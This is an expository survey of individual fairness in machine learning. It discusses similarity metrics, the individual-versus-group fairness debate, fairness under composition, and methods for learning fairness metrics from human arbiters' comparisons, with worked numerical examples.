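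The example also takes for granted that we know what "equal ability" means. Suppose Maria and Tom had equal potential at birth, but Tom's school taught him more, so he is now better prepared for college. Whether they are alike depends on what the college wants to reward, and Friedler and colleagues describe several possible policies. A college might admit students on their achievement and intelligence when they apply, in which case Tom's higher score may be accurate. It might look for innate potential, regardless of what has happened since birth. Or it might see itself as a social equaliser and ask what applicants would be like if they had all come from the same class background. A college with either of the first two aims could make either assumption about its data, but one that wants to be an equaliser has already chosen to treat the groups as equal. Friedler and colleagues cite the economist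 John Roemer, who attributes such disagreements to different views about the age at which society should equalise opportunity, after which individuals are responsible for their own choices and effort.

Either assumption can harm applicants if it is wrong. If the groups really differ in the relevant traits and a college imposes parity, some applicants lose their places to less able ones from the other group. If the recorded scores exaggerate the difference between the groups and the college applies individual fairness to those scores, its admissions decisions reproduce the exaggeration. Friedler and colleagues conclude that one must choose an assumption before choosing a fairness method.

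Friedler and colleagues class Dwork and colleagues' paper under "what you see is what you get", arguing that the true distances are otherwise unknowable. This label fits a metric made from raw scores, but it doesn't fit the paper well, because the paper discusses adding points to scores. Friedler and colleagues allow an exception where somebody can specify how the construct space maps to the observed space, and adding points for poor schooling is a crude attempt to specify that mapping.

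### The same beliefs behind individual and group measures

Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, uses this point to question whether the two kinds of fairness conflict. He argues that people who seem to disagree about individual and group fairness usually disagree about why the groups differ.

One of his sources is luck egalitarianism, the view that inequalities are unjust if they result from brute luck. A college panel that holds this view might conclude that applicants from group A score lower because they face more adversity. It could then require statistical parity, or it could instead build the same belief into a similarity metric. If the panel thinks that adversity lowers scores in A by an average of 100 points, it can treat an applicant from A who scored 1500 as similar to one from B who scored 1600.

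A panel that puts the gap down to personal choices also has two options. It can use a metric based on raw scores, or it can adopt a group measure called equal calibration. Under this standard, predicted chances must match actual outcomes equally well in both groups. Binns sets out the options like this:

| Belief about the gap | Individual measure | Group measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It comes from personal choices | Metric on raw scores | Equal calibration |
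| It comes from unjust structures | Metric adjusted for group | Statistical parity |

The familiar conflict between a raw metric and statistical parity arises because they rest on different beliefs. An adjusted metric conflicts with equal calibration for the same reason, but in that case the individual measure is the one that corrects for injustice. Two group measures can also conflict with each other.

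Binns applies this to a bank whose records show that men repay loans more often than women. The bank finds that its clerks were more lenient with men about deadlines, and that women were more often single parents with unpredictable expenses. It could reweight its data to bring the approval rates together, or it could correct the women's repayment records before measuring similarity. Under either policy, a man might complain that he lost a loan to a "less qualified" woman, even though avoiding this complaint was supposed to be an advantage of individual fairness. According to Binns, the man is really disputing the bank's explanation of the gap.

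Binns shows that the two kinds of measure can express the same belief but lead to different decisions. If the average gap between A and B is 150 points and the panel corrects for 100 of them, the metric still permits some difference in admission rates, whereas parity permits none. A metric can also take account of disadvantages unrelated to the listed groups. In another of Binns's examples, two candidates have the same exam score, but one took the exam in her second language, so she may be more competent. Parity between racial groups would not account for this. Parity is much easier to apply, though, and Binns concedes that decision-makers have no clear process for determining a metric. He adds that people may reasonably question whether the decision-maker has any right to settle such matters.

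Binns also denies that individual fairness treats people as individuals in the fullest sense. Some legal philosophers hold that justice requires a judge to consider each case on its own, including any unusual circumstances. A similarity metric can't do this, because it gives the same position to everyone with the same recorded features. He therefore regards individual fairness as a form of generalisation about very small groups.

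### One metric for each task

Similarity depends on the task. Two people may be close together as candidates for a technology job but far apart as buyers of household goods, so a single metric would fail at one of these tasks. If it put them close together, a shop couldn't advertise mainly to the one who wants its products, and if it put them far apart, an employer could show one of them fewer job advertisements.

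Separate metrics solve this problem but create another, because the systems that use them interact. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, imagine a web page with space for one advertisement. A household-goods company and an employer each decide, with some probability, whether to bid for a visitor's attention. Suppose the household-goods company pays more and wins whenever both bid. If it bids with probability p and the employer with probability p′, the visitor sees the job advertisement with probability

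(1 − p) p′.

Nina and Paul are equally qualified, so their distance for the job is 0, and the employer bids for each of them 80% of the time. Nina is more likely to buy household goods, so their distance for that task is 0.5, and the household goods company bids for Nina 60% of the time and for Paul 10%. Each advertiser satisfies the Lipschitz condition for its own task. But the job advertisement appears only when the employer bids and the household goods company doesn't, so Nina sees it 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% of the time and Paul sees it 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the time.

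Dwork and Ilvento prove that this can happen for any two tasks with non-trivial metrics, whatever rule decides which bidder wins. They show that some pairs of fair advertisers combine unfairly, but not how many do. As evidence that the problem is real, they cite a study by Lambrecht and Tucker in which advertising intended to be gender-neutral reached men and women unevenly because other advertisers competed hard for the attention of certain groups.

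The earlier guarantee covers later steps that use only the outcome of a fair decision. It doesn't apply here because Nina's chance of seeing the job advertisement also depends on what another company thinks of her as a shopper.

Dwork and Ilvento's remedy is to choose the task at random before considering any bids, and then run only the classifier for that task. With even odds, the results for Nina and Paul are:

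| | Nina | Paul |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Job advertisement, competing bids | 32% | 72% |
| Job advertisement, task chosen first | 40% | 40% |
| Household advertisement, task chosen first | 30% | 5% |
| Empty space, competing bids | 8% | 18% |
| Empty space, task chosen first | 30% | 55% |

Both tasks are now fair, since the 25-percentage-point gap for household goods is within the permitted 50. But the remedy leaves much more space unsold, so the website has little incentive to adopt it voluntarily.

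Unfairness can also build up within one task. Suppose five equally good colleges each give one applicant a 10% chance of admission and another a 20% chance, and the metric permits a difference of 10 percentage points. If the colleges decide independently, the first applicant has a 41% chance of getting into at least one of them and the second has a 67% chance. Most applicants care about this combined chance, and it differs by 26 points even though each college complied with the metric. Dwork and Ilvento add that admission may be of little use without enough financial aid, so an auditor might need to look at the chance of getting both from at least one college. A regulator therefore has to specify which outcome the metric applies to, as well as which traits it compares.

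### Values without a common scale

So far we have assumed that a regulator who has chosen a task and the traits that matter could, in principle, express how alike two people are as a number. Fleisher argues that this is impossible for many tasks because the moral values involved are incommensurable, meaning that there is no common measure for trading one off against another.

In his example, an admissions committee has several goals, including promoting intellectual achievement, diversity and a nurturing community. Bridget and Claire both have a grade average of 3.8 and an SAT score of 1300. Bridget has volunteered for charity and Claire has won several science competitions, and the committee can't decide between them. Then it learns that Claire has retaken the SAT and scored 1320.

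Philosophers call a small improvement like this a sweetening. If the two candidates had been exactly equal, 20 extra points would have made Claire the better choice. But the committee could reasonably remain undecided, so Fleisher infers that the candidates were not equal, even though neither was better. Philosophers disagree about how to describe this. Ruth Chang adds a fourth relation, parity (unrelated to statistical parity), to better, worse and equal, while John Broome thinks it is vague which option is better. Fleisher's argument works on either account.

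To apply it to distances, he introduces Alice, an ideal applicant. The committee can't choose between Bridget (B) and Claire (C), so he puts them equally far from Alice (A). It still can't choose after Claire improves (C⁺), so Bridget and the improved Claire must also be equally far from Alice. But Claire has certainly come closer to the ideal. This gives

d(A, B) = d(A, C), d(A, B) = d(A, C⁺) and d(A, C⁺) < d(A, C),

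and no numbers satisfy all three.

The weak step is inferring equal distance from indecision. Fleisher has just argued that the committee's indecision doesn't mean the candidates are equal, so it is unclear why the metric should represent that indecision as equality. Distance also doesn't measure merit. As Dwork and colleagues remark, a credit score looks like a measure of quality because it has only one dimension, but this reading is no longer obvious when a metric covers several attributes. The committee could put Bridget 0.1 from Claire both before and after the retake, and put the two versions of Claire 0.02 apart. These distances satisfy all the axioms and limit how differently the committee may treat the candidates, without ranking them.

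This reply doesn't fully answer the argument. Any metric that includes Alice has to place Bridget closer to her than Claire is, farther away, or at the same distance. If charity work and science prizes have no common scale, there may be no correct answer, and any number the committee picks will be its own choice. This is a serious objection to the idea that the metric records ground truth. It is a weaker objection to a metric that people adopt by agreement, since they can agree on how to weigh charity work against science prizes without believing that only one weighting is correct.

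Fleisher considers replacing the numbers with a partial ranking of who is more similar to whom. He finds the idea promising, but a ranking would restrict decisions less because it doesn't record how large the differences are. It would also have to treat Bridget and both versions of Claire as tied, although Claire's second application is clearly better than her first. He thinks group measures avoid the difficulty because they only require an auditor to know who belongs to which group.

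### Judgments of similarity that don't behave like distances

Even where a number is possible, people's judgments of similarity may not follow the rules for distances, as the psychologist Amos Tversky argued in *Features of Similarity* (1977). People in his experiments tended to rate North Korea as more similar to China than China is to North Korea, which violates symmetry, the rule that a distance is the same in both directions. More generally, they rated a less prominent country as more similar to a prominent one than the other way round.

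Tversky explained this by supposing that people compare lists of features. Write A and B for the features of two things, a and b. Then

similarity of a to b = θ f(A and B) − α f(A but not B) − β f(B but not A),

where f measures how much a set of features matters and θ, α and β are weights. When people ask how similar a is to b, they concentrate on a, so α is larger than β. Suppose that someone knows 5 features that the two countries share, 3 that only North Korea has and 10 that only China has, and that f simply counts them. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.2, the similarity of North Korea to China is 5 − 1.5 − 2 = 1.5, and the similarity of China to North Korea is 5 − 5 − 0.6 = −0.6.

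Tversky also questioned the triangle inequality, using an example he offered as a reason for doubt rather than a refutation. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are near each other, and Cuba was similar to Russia in its politics, but Jamaica and Russia were hardly similar.

The basis for comparing the countries changes from geography to politics halfway through the example. A metric for a single task is supposed to prevent this by fixing what counts as similar, but the same shift can happen when the task has several criteria. An admissions committee member might find one applicant similar to a second because both volunteer, and the second similar to a third because both have won science prizes, yet see nothing in common between the first and the third.

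How much this matters depends on how people use the metric. Dwork and colleagues' definition requires symmetry, but asymmetric judgments are easy to repair. The gap between Maria's chances and Tom's is the same in either order, so if a panel gives two different distances for the pair, the smaller one is the limit on that gap. The definition does not require the triangle inequality.

Some methods of learning a metric need the triangle inequality, including Ilvento's (2020), which learns from an arbiter's comparisons. According to Fleisher, most later research on individual fairness requires a true metric, though Bechavod, Jung and Wu (2020) need only a function that returns a number for each pair. His argument about incommensurable values applies to any function that returns such a number, so giving up the triangle inequality doesn't answer it.

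## Learning the metric from an arbiter's comparisons

Even if nobody can write a metric down, experts may be able to say how far apart particular people are. Dwork and colleagues suggested asking a panel for such distances. Experts are expensive, so the panel can judge only a small fraction of the pairs, and an algorithm has to infer the rest.

They expected ordinary machine learning to supply many of the distances within a group, and wanted human insight mainly for comparisons between groups. One idea was to build a metric for the majority first, then have people who know the minority match each minority member with a similar majority member.

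Dwork and colleagues also asked how many pairs the panel would have to judge to keep the distortion below a bound C. Distortion is the largest factor by which a learned distance differs from the true one, in either direction. With C = 2, a pair whose true distance is 0.2 could have a learned distance between 0.1 and 0.4. They didn't give a number, but they pointed to research on spanners. A spanner stores only some of the distances between points, and the length of the shortest route through the stored ones is used to estimate any other distance.

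A spanner can overestimate the distance between two people but never underestimate it, because a detour is never shorter than the direct distance. Overestimates are the dangerous kind of error for fairness. If the learned distance is 0.4 and the true distance is 0.2, a lender may give two people chances of a loan that differ by 40 percentage points instead of 20. Dividing every learned distance by C removes this danger, because a pair whose true distance is 0.2 then gets a distance between 0.05 and 0.2. Everyone keeps the protection they would have under the true metric, though the rule becomes stricter than necessary.

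### What the arbiter has to know

In *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, Ilvento (2019) develops a full procedure for learning a metric from human judgments. She holds that people can recognise fairness in context without being able to define it. She assumes that some people have an intuitive sense of who is similar to whom for a given task, and that they will answer suitable questions about it consistently. She calls such a person, or a group of them, a human fairness arbiter.

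The arbiter has to be honest, free of explicit bias and knowledgeable about the task. She also has to understand how history and culture affect the signs we use to judge ability. To build a metric for screening applications from junior software engineers, Ilvento might consult personnel staff, managers and engineers who know how an applicant's earlier preparation affects their résumé.

In her main results, Ilvento also assumes a single arbiter, or several who agree on everything. She further assumes that the arbiter never changes her mind during the questioning and that the arbiter's numerical answers never contradict her comparisons.

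Ilvento considers numerical questions, such as how far apart two people are on a scale from 0 to 1, very hard to answer. Few people are used to giving such numbers, and each new answer has to be consistent with all the earlier ones. A triplet query asks only whether person a is more similar to person b or to person c. Ilvento expects this to be much easier, especially when the people differ a lot, and notes that computer vision researchers have used such questions successfully. She also uses quad queries, which ask whether a and b are closer together than x and y and take slightly more effort because the arbiter has to consider four people.

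### Estimates that are never too high

Ilvento looks for a submetric, an approximation D′ that never exceeds the true distance D:

D′(u, v) ≤ D(u, v) for every pair u and v.

A system that satisfies the Lipschitz condition under D′ also satisfies it under D. If an approximation can exceed the true distance by at most a known amount α, we can get a submetric by subtracting α from every estimate and replacing any negative result with 0.

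A function that assigns distance 0 to every pair is also a submetric, but a useless one. Ilvento therefore asks for what share of pairs a submetric preserves at least a given fraction of the true distance. For example, a submetric might preserve at least half of the distance for 90% of pairs.

To construct one, she picks a person r, whom she calls a representative, and finds out how far everyone else is from r. The estimate for any two people is the difference between their distances from r:

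D′(u, v) = |D(r, u) − D(r, v)|.

Suppose u is 0.2 from r and v is 0.7 from r. By the triangle inequality, 0.7 ≤ 0.2 + D(u, v), so the distance between u and v is at least 0.5. If the true distance is 0.6, the estimate of 0.5 is slightly low, which is safe. The triangle inequality also implies that the distance is at most 0.9, which is the estimate a spanner would give.

If the arbiter's judgments violate the triangle inequality, the true distance between u and v might be only 0.3, and the estimate of 0.5 would permit too large a difference in treatment.

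Another difficulty is that two people can be equally far from r without being alike. If v and w are both 0.7 from r, the estimated distance between them is 0. A second representative, s, may separate them. If v is 0.1 from s and w is 0.5 from s, they must be at least 0.4 apart. Both 0 and 0.4 are lower limits on the same distance, so the method can safely keep the larger one. For every pair, it keeps the largest lower limit obtained from any representative.

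Ilvento proves that the estimate from r falls short of the true distance by at most twice the distance from r to the nearer of the two people. In the first example, u is 0.2 from r, so the shortfall can't exceed 0.4, and it is actually 0.1. The estimates are therefore good for people close to a representative.

### Sorting people with easy questions

With 1,000 people, asking the arbiter for each person's numerical distance from r would take 999 hard questions. Ilvento replaces most of these questions with triplet comparisons.

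The arbiter first sorts everyone by distance from the representative r. To place a new person in a partly sorted list, she says whether that person or the one in the middle of the list is more similar to r. Each answer rules out half of the remaining list, so about ten questions are enough for a list of 1,000. Sorting 1,000 people around one representative takes on the order of 10,000 triplet questions, compared with 499,500 if she considered every pair.

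The arbiter then gives numerical distances from r for a few people in the sorted list, starting with the person nearest to r and the person farthest from it. If the two distances differ by no more than a chosen step, everyone between those two people gets the smaller distance. Otherwise, the procedure splits the list in the middle and repeats this on each half. For example, with a step of 0.1, everyone in a stretch of the list that begins at 0.30 and ends at 0.38 gets 0.30. For 1,000 people, the procedure takes fewer than 100 numerical answers.

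Rounding can make an estimate too high. Suppose u is 0.29 from r, which the procedure rounds down to 0.2, while v is exactly 0.3 from r, which rounding leaves unchanged. The estimate for the pair is then 0.1 instead of 0.01. The excess is never more than the rounding step of 0.1, so subtracting 0.1 from every estimate ensures that none is too high. But this also lowers the estimate in the first example from 0.5 to 0.4.

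Each additional representative needs its own sorted list. Ilvento merges the lists with quad queries, so that the arbiter gives numerical distances for one long list instead of many short ones. With ten representatives and 1,000 people, the arbiter answers about 100,000 triplet queries and 33,000 quad queries.

At ten seconds per question, an arbiter would need about 28 hours for one representative and about 370 hours for ten, and few people could compare three job applications in ten seconds. Several arbiters can share the comparisons if they agree with one another.

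### How many representatives

If we know what kind of metric to expect, a few representatives may be enough. Suppose people differ along only two dimensions, and the metric is the straight-line distance. Then we can locate everyone from their distances to three well-placed representatives. Ilvento thinks simple metrics like this are more likely than they first appear. An arbiter can't compare two whole college applications line by line in her head, so she probably judges students on a few general traits such as talent and work ethic.

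Otherwise, Ilvento picks representatives at random. Consider everyone who has at least a share b of the population close to them. To put a representative fairly near all of these people, with a probability of failure of at most δ, it is enough to pick

(1/b) ln(1/(bδ))

representatives, where ln is the natural logarithm. If b is 4% and δ is 5%, the formula gives 156. Sorting 1,000 people around 156 representatives would take more than 1.5 million triplets, about three times the number of pairs. The method saves effort only in larger populations, because the number of representatives stays the same as the population grows. For example, 10,000 people form nearly 50 million pairs but would need about 21 million triplets.

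Ilvento calls her guarantees conservative. She suggests that in practice it may work better to assume some structure for the metric and check the estimates against a sample of the arbiter's answers. Her results are mathematical, and she left experiments to later researchers.

### People the arbiter has never seen

The sorted lists cover only the people in them, but a college will also need distances between next year's applicants. Ilvento proposes training classifiers to predict yes-or-no answers from recorded features, such as whether a person is within 0.4 of r.

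Suppose nine classifiers cover the thresholds 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9. For a new applicant, the classifiers up to 0.4 output no and the rest output yes, which puts her distance from r between 0.4 and 0.5. If the classifier for 0.8 wrongly outputs no, the band from 0.4 to 0.5 still matches eight of the nine outputs. No other band matches more than seven, so the method still chooses 0.4 to 0.5.

Ilvento proves that if classifiers can learn these answers accurately, then with high probability the resulting metric exceeds the true distance by more than the step for only a small share of pairs. This is weaker than the original guarantee, which covered every pair. Ilvento also assumes that the recorded features contain enough information.

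Ilvento compares the arbiter to a translator between the recorded data and the traits that matter, which Friedler and colleagues placed in the construct space. She admits that arbiters may agree about applicants even though no classifier can reproduce their judgments from the recorded features. In that case, she suggests trying another learning method or leaving the decisions to people, since she regards automation in sensitive settings as "a privilege and not a right".

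### Arbiters who hesitate or disagree

An arbiter may be unable to say whether r is more similar to someone 0.50 away or someone 0.52 away. Ilvento's relaxed model lets the arbiter answer "too close to call" and describes her precision with two constants, α_L and α_H. She always gives that answer when the two distances differ by at most α_L, and always correctly identifies the closer person when they differ by at least α_H. In between, she may do either. Her numerical answers may also be off by up to α_H.

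The procedure groups people whom the arbiter can't tell apart, and the arbiter gives one number per group. If α_L is 0.04, about 25 numbers are enough, no matter how many people there are. Sorting is also quicker, because the procedure places each new person among about 25 groups instead of up to 1,000 people.

The estimates are less accurate, though. A person's recorded distance from r can be off by up to α_H because of the numerical answer and up to another α_H because of the grouping. An estimate for two people combines two such errors, so it can be off by up to 4α_H, or 0.2 if α_H is 0.05. Subtracting 0.2 to make the estimates safe would reduce an estimate of 0.5 to 0.3, and any pair with an estimate of 0.2 or less would have to get equal treatment. The relaxed model still assumes that the arbiter never misjudges a large difference.

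When several arbiters disagree slightly about a distance, Ilvento suggests using the smallest of their answers. If one says 0.5 and another says 0.4, a limit of 0.4 satisfies both. But then the arbiter who sees the least difference between two people always decides how differently a system may treat them.

When arbiters seriously disagree, Ilvento wants them to discuss it, perhaps with outsiders present. One arbiter may know more about a particular group, or the records may contain an error. Society may also have no settled view of similarity for the task, in which case she thinks a fair procedure may be a better goal than a metric. She would worry about any system in which arbiters never disagreed. Under her method, arbiters would argue about particular people, and she hopes they would agree more easily than if they argued about hypothetical cases or group statistics.

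Ilvento leaves open who should serve as an arbiter. She asks, for instance, whether historically disadvantaged groups should choose some of the arbiters and whether candidates should have to pass a test for bias. If an organisation keeps a separate submetric for each arbiter, it can add or remove an arbiter later without repeating all the work.

Honest arbiters can still have biases they don't know about. An arbiter who compares hundreds of people with the same representative may also become anchored, meaning the repeated reference point distorts her judgment. Ilvento suggests looking for hidden bias by asking the arbiter whether a trait such as race or gender should affect a particular comparison. If she says no, other arbiters can make the same comparison with that information removed or altered, and a different answer would call for further discussion. This won't catch every bias, because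 a résumé contains many other clues to race and gender.

The arbiter may also need more facts than the file contains. Ilvento gives the example of a student who spent a year away from school. A year off for illness is very different from a year's suspension, and the arbiter should be able to find out which it was.

### When the learned metric contradicts the arbiter

Even if the arbiter's answers are perfect, the learned metric can reverse her comparisons. Suppose a is 0.3 from b and 0.6 from c, so the arbiter says that a is more similar to b than to c. The only representative is 0.5 from a, 0.8 from b and 0.5 from c. The estimated distance is |0.5 − 0.8| = 0.3 between a and b, but |0.5 − 0.5| = 0 between a and c. A system that obeys this metric must treat a and c identically, but may treat a and b differently.

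This doesn't violate individual fairness, because no estimate exceeds the true distance. Ilvento is still uneasy about it, and gives the example of a tax system that charges the richest and poorest people the same rate and the middle class a different one. Most people would call this unfair because it treats very different people alike. More representatives make such reversals less likely but require asking the arbiter more questions.

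### An arbiter who judges whole systems

In *Abstracting Fairness*, Dwork, Ilvento, Rothblum and Sur (2020) use an arbiter, which they call a fairness oracle, that judges whole classifiers instead of comparing people. It accepts or rejects a classifier together with the context in which an organisation would use it. They assume that the oracle understands what is truly fair, and they allow several classifiers with different outcomes to be fair in the same context.

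The paper gives a procedure for recovering this understanding from the oracle's verdicts, and shows that a weaker oracle is enough to approximate it. Every fair classifier also yields a rough metric, in which people who get the same decision are at distance 0 and people who get different decisions are at distance 1. For example, if a fair classifier approves Ana and Ben and refuses Carla, the rough metric requires a lender to treat Ana and Ben equally but places no limit on how differently the lender treats Carla. This metric can't distinguish a distance of 0.1 from one of 0.4. The paper also gives a more precise procedure that works under an extra technical condition.

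Accepting or rejecting a system is simpler than giving a distance, but the arbiter has to understand the whole system to do it. The paper therefore connects its results to interpretability, which aims to make systems clear enough for a person to recognise and reject the unfair ones.

### Learning from answers that contain mistakes

The method in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (Olson, Deng and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that arbiters answer correctly, and it needs no numerical questions. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor is asked whether one chest X-ray is more similar to a second or to a third in its evidence of pneumonia.

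In exchange, they make two assumptions that Ilvento avoids. They assume that the true metric is a Mahalanobis distance, so that learning it means learning a matrix. They also assume that the arbiter's mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. Researchers also use this model to train language models on human preferences. For a question about whether person i is more similar to j or to k, the probability that the arbiter chooses j is

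1 / (1 + exp(d(i, j)² − d(i, k)²)).

The chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between the two squared distances:

| Difference between squared distances | Chance of a correct answer |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 52% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 4 | 98% |

In the earlier example of test scores and coaching, one matrix put Ana at distance 0 from Ben and 1 from Carla. If asked whether Ana is more similar to Ben or to Carla, an arbiter with this metric in mind would say Ben 73% of the time and mistakenly say Carla the other 27%.

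The model accounts for random mistakes but not systematic ones. If an arbiter consistently overrates applicants from famous schools, her answers will fit a metric that gives weight to famous schools, and asking her more questions will only increase the statistical confidence in that metric. The model also assumes that distances are symmetric, so it cannot represent the asymmetric judgments that Tversky found.

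To learn the matrix, Olson and colleagues look for the one under which the arbiter's actual answers would have been most likely. They use gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the numbers in the matrix by a small amount in the direction that most improves the fit. From an arbitrary starting point, this might not reach the right answer quickly. They therefore begin with a rough estimate, which they compute in three steps:

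1. For each person i, the algorithm sets up a random walk among the other people. The walk tends to move towards people whom the arbiter judged to be farther from i, so it spends most of its time at the people who are least like i.
2. The logarithm of the share of time spent at each person gives that person's squared distance from i, plus an unknown constant. Subtracting averages removes the constants.
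3. A calculation with eigenvectors, which here find the main directions in which people differ, turns these distances into a first version of the matrix. This is why the method's beginning is called spectral.

Starting from this estimate, Olson and colleagues prove that the error in the matrix after T steps of gradient descent is at most a constant times

e^(−T) + 1/n,

where n is the number of people. The first term soon becomes negligible, so the remaining error roughly halves when the number of people doubles. The theorem doesn't give the constant, and it relies on technical assumptions about how the features vary. It also assumes that the arbiter answers a fixed share of all possible triplets. Twice as many people form about eight times as many triplets, so halving the error takes about eight times as many answers.

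### Tests with simulated answers

Olson and colleagues used simulated answers in their experiments, not human ones. For each dataset, they generated a random matrix to serve as the true metric, then simulated answers with errors that follow the Bradley-Terry model. The experiments therefore test whether the algorithm can recover a metric when its assumptions hold, but not whether human judgments satisfy those assumptions.

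The artificial datasets had 120 people with 20 features each. The true matrices had rank 3, so the distance between two people depended on only three weighted combinations of the features. Ilvento's remark about arbiters who judge students on a few general traits makes such a low rank plausible but isn't evidence for it. The real datasets, which Olson and colleagues reduced to 20 features, covered topics such as employment in the United States, credit-card defaults in Taiwan and diabetes. The learned matrix approached the true one quickly in all the settings.

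The simulated arbiter answered more than 400,000 questions about 120 people, who form only 7,140 pairs. There are 842,520 possible triplet questions about them, and the experiments included each with a probability of one half. At ten seconds an answer, a person would need over 1,100 hours to answer as many. Far fewer answers might be enough, because a rank-3 matrix for 20 features has just 57 free numbers, but these experiments did not vary the share of triplets.

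Olson and colleagues then used a method called SenSeI to train neural networks to be fair under the learned metric, and checked whether they were also fair under the true one. For their main measure, they searched for altered versions of each person that are close to the original under the metric but on which the system does much worse. The measure is the ratio of the system's error on the altered version to its error on the original, so a value near 1 suggests that the system is fair. They also report the largest ratio of difference in treatment to distance over all pairs of people, which is closer to the Lipschitz condition. Some of their results follow.

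| Dataset | Main measure, learned metric | Main measure, true metric | Largest ratio, learned metric | Largest ratio, true metric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial, independent features | 1.007 | 1.003 | 20.0 | 14.2 |
| Artificial, mildly correlated features | 0.999 | 1.002 | 13.6 | 26.1 |
| Employment | 1.000 | 0.998 | 7.4 | 6.4 |
| Credit-card default | 0.998 | 1.003 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| Diabetes | 1.001 | 1.000 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
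| Crime in communities | 1.110 | 1.183 | 6.2 | 5.9 |

On the main measure, the two metrics gave results within 1% of each other for all five datasets in the body of the paper. For the crime data, in the appendix, the gap was 6.2%. These small gaps are encouraging, but most of the values are so close to 1 that a poor metric might have produced similar ones. A comparison with a deliberately wrong metric would have helped settle this, but Olson and colleagues don't report one.

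The largest ratios agree much less closely, with gaps from about 1% to 160%. Olson and colleagues point out that this measure is unstable, because it depends on a single pair and a tiny error in a very small distance can change it a lot. That is a good reason not to use it alone, but it still matters because the Lipschitz condition is supposed to protect every pair, including the worst-treated one. In the data with mildly correlated features, the worst violation under the true metric was almost twice as large as an auditor using the learned metric would have found.

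### What sets the scale

Comparisons show which people are closer together, but the Lipschitz condition also requires a scale. In the earlier loan example, the best fair chances for applicants A, B and C were 0.4, 0.3 and 0. If we double the distances between them, an arbiter who makes no mistakes will answer every triplet query as before, but the lender's best fair chances become 0.8, 0.6 and 0.

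Ilvento gets the scale from the arbiter's numerical answers. Olson and colleagues don't ask for numerical answers, so their method has to infer the scale from how often the arbiter makes mistakes. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if an arbiter chooses Ben over Carla as more similar to Ana 73% of the time, Carla's squared distance from Ana is 1 greater than Ben's. For an arbiter who chooses Ben 98% of the time, the difference is 4. If Ana and Ben are at distance 0, the distance between Ana and Carla is 1 for the first arbiter and 2 for the second.

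The second arbiter may hold the same view of the three applicants as the first and only be more careful, but a system trained on her answers could treat Ana and Carla twice as differently. If an arbiter never made a mistake, larger distances would always fit her answers better, so no scale would fit best. When a panel answers, the 27% who choose Carla may hold a different view of who is similar rather than be mistaken, in which case the scale partly reflects how much the panel agrees.

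The definition of fairness that Olson and colleagues use allows the difference in treatment to be up to l times the distance. A regulator could use the multiplier l to correct the scale of the learned distances, but she can't determine its value from the comparisons. If the learned distances are in the right proportions, one numerical judgment would be enough to set the scale, such as the arbiters agreeing that two particular applicants are 0.2 apart.

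## Enforcing similar treatment with partial knowledge of the metric

A lender can satisfy the Lipschitz condition without knowing every distance, for example by giving everyone the same odds. Several groups have therefore tried to train fair classifiers with only partial knowledge of the metric or of the people it covers. *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (2026) notes that task-specific metrics are still rarely available in practice, so auditors commonly check a finished system by comparing its decisions about people who have similar records. But training methods that lack the full metric have to weaken the original guarantee, which covered every pair of people.

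### Fairness for most pairs

*Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning* (Rothblum and Yona, 2018) assumes that the lender knows the whole metric but has seen only a random sample of the people. A classifier that is perfectly fair within the sample can still be unfair to people outside it. Suppose one person in 10,000 belongs to a certain religious community, and the lender trains on 1,000 applicants. The sample has about a 90% chance of containing no members of the community. In that case, a classifier that refuses every member would pass every check on the training data.

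Rothblum and Yona therefore allow some violations. Write h(x) for person x's chance of approval. A classifier is approximately metric-fair if, for two people x and y drawn at random from the population,

P(|h(x) − h(y)| > d(x, y) + γ) ≤ α.

The slack γ is the amount by which a difference in treatment may exceed the distance before it counts as a violation, and α is the share of pairs allowed to be in violation. Rothblum and Yona prove that a classifier that meets this weaker standard on a large enough sample very probably comes close to meeting it in the whole population. This holds if the lender chose the classifier from a class that isn't too flexible.

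Even an α of 0.01 allows 4,995 violations among 1,000 people, who form 499,500 pairs. Suppose all 1,000 are equally creditworthy loan applicants, and a lender gives 995 of them an 80% chance of a loan and the other five no chance. Each of the five forms a violating pair with each of the 995, which makes 4,975 violations. The classifier is therefore approximately metric-fair even though it treats five people unfairly. If it gave a sixth person no chance, there would be 5,964 violations, which is more than α allows.

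Rothblum and Yona acknowledge that their standard guarantees nothing to any single individual. It still protects every group whose share of the population is much larger than α, including groups nobody thought of in advance. If α is 0.01, for instance, at most 10% of people can be in violation with more than 10% of the population. The same holds for any two fractions whose product is at least α.

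The lender could also spread the violations across all the applicants. If each of the 1,000 applicants were in violation with nine others, there would be only 4,500 violating pairs. In a varied population, an applicant may closely resemble no more than nine others, and the lender could then ignore every comparison that matters to her. So α has to be much smaller than the share of pairs that are close, which may be far below 1%.

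Requiring perfect fairness instead can make learning impossible in practice. Rothblum and Yona construct two metrics to show this. The first puts everyone at distance 1 from everyone else, so the Lipschitz condition has no effect. The second gives each person who should be approved a hidden counterpart at distance 0 who should be refused. A perfectly fair classifier must give both the same chance of approval, so it does no better than guessing. Rothblum and Yona use cryptography to hide the counterparts, so no efficient algorithm can tell which metric it has. An efficient algorithm that must never be unfair therefore has to guess even under the first metric, where a perfectly accurate classifier would have been fair.

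They admit that these metrics are contrived. Approximate fairness avoids the problem because an α of 0.01 allows a classifier to ignore all the hidden pairs. 1,000 people would form only 500 of them, or 0.1% of all pairs. But each person may then get different odds from the only person who is exactly like her.

Standard optimisation software does not easily handle counts of violations, so their efficient algorithms limit the average amount by which differences in treatment exceed the distances. If this average is at most 0.0005, the difference in treatment can exceed the distance by more than 0.05 for at most 1% of pairs, since 1% of 0.05 is 0.0005. The algorithms cover linear and logistic regression, two common ways of turning weighted features into a probability. They produce classifiers that are nearly as accurate as, or more accurate than, the best perfectly fair classifier of the same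 kind.

### Averages over many comparisons

Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, consider a lender that doesn't know the metric. A panel gives it numerical distances for a random sample of pairs, which may contain errors but must be right on average. Kim and colleagues assume nothing about the metric's form, not even that it satisfies the triangle inequality.

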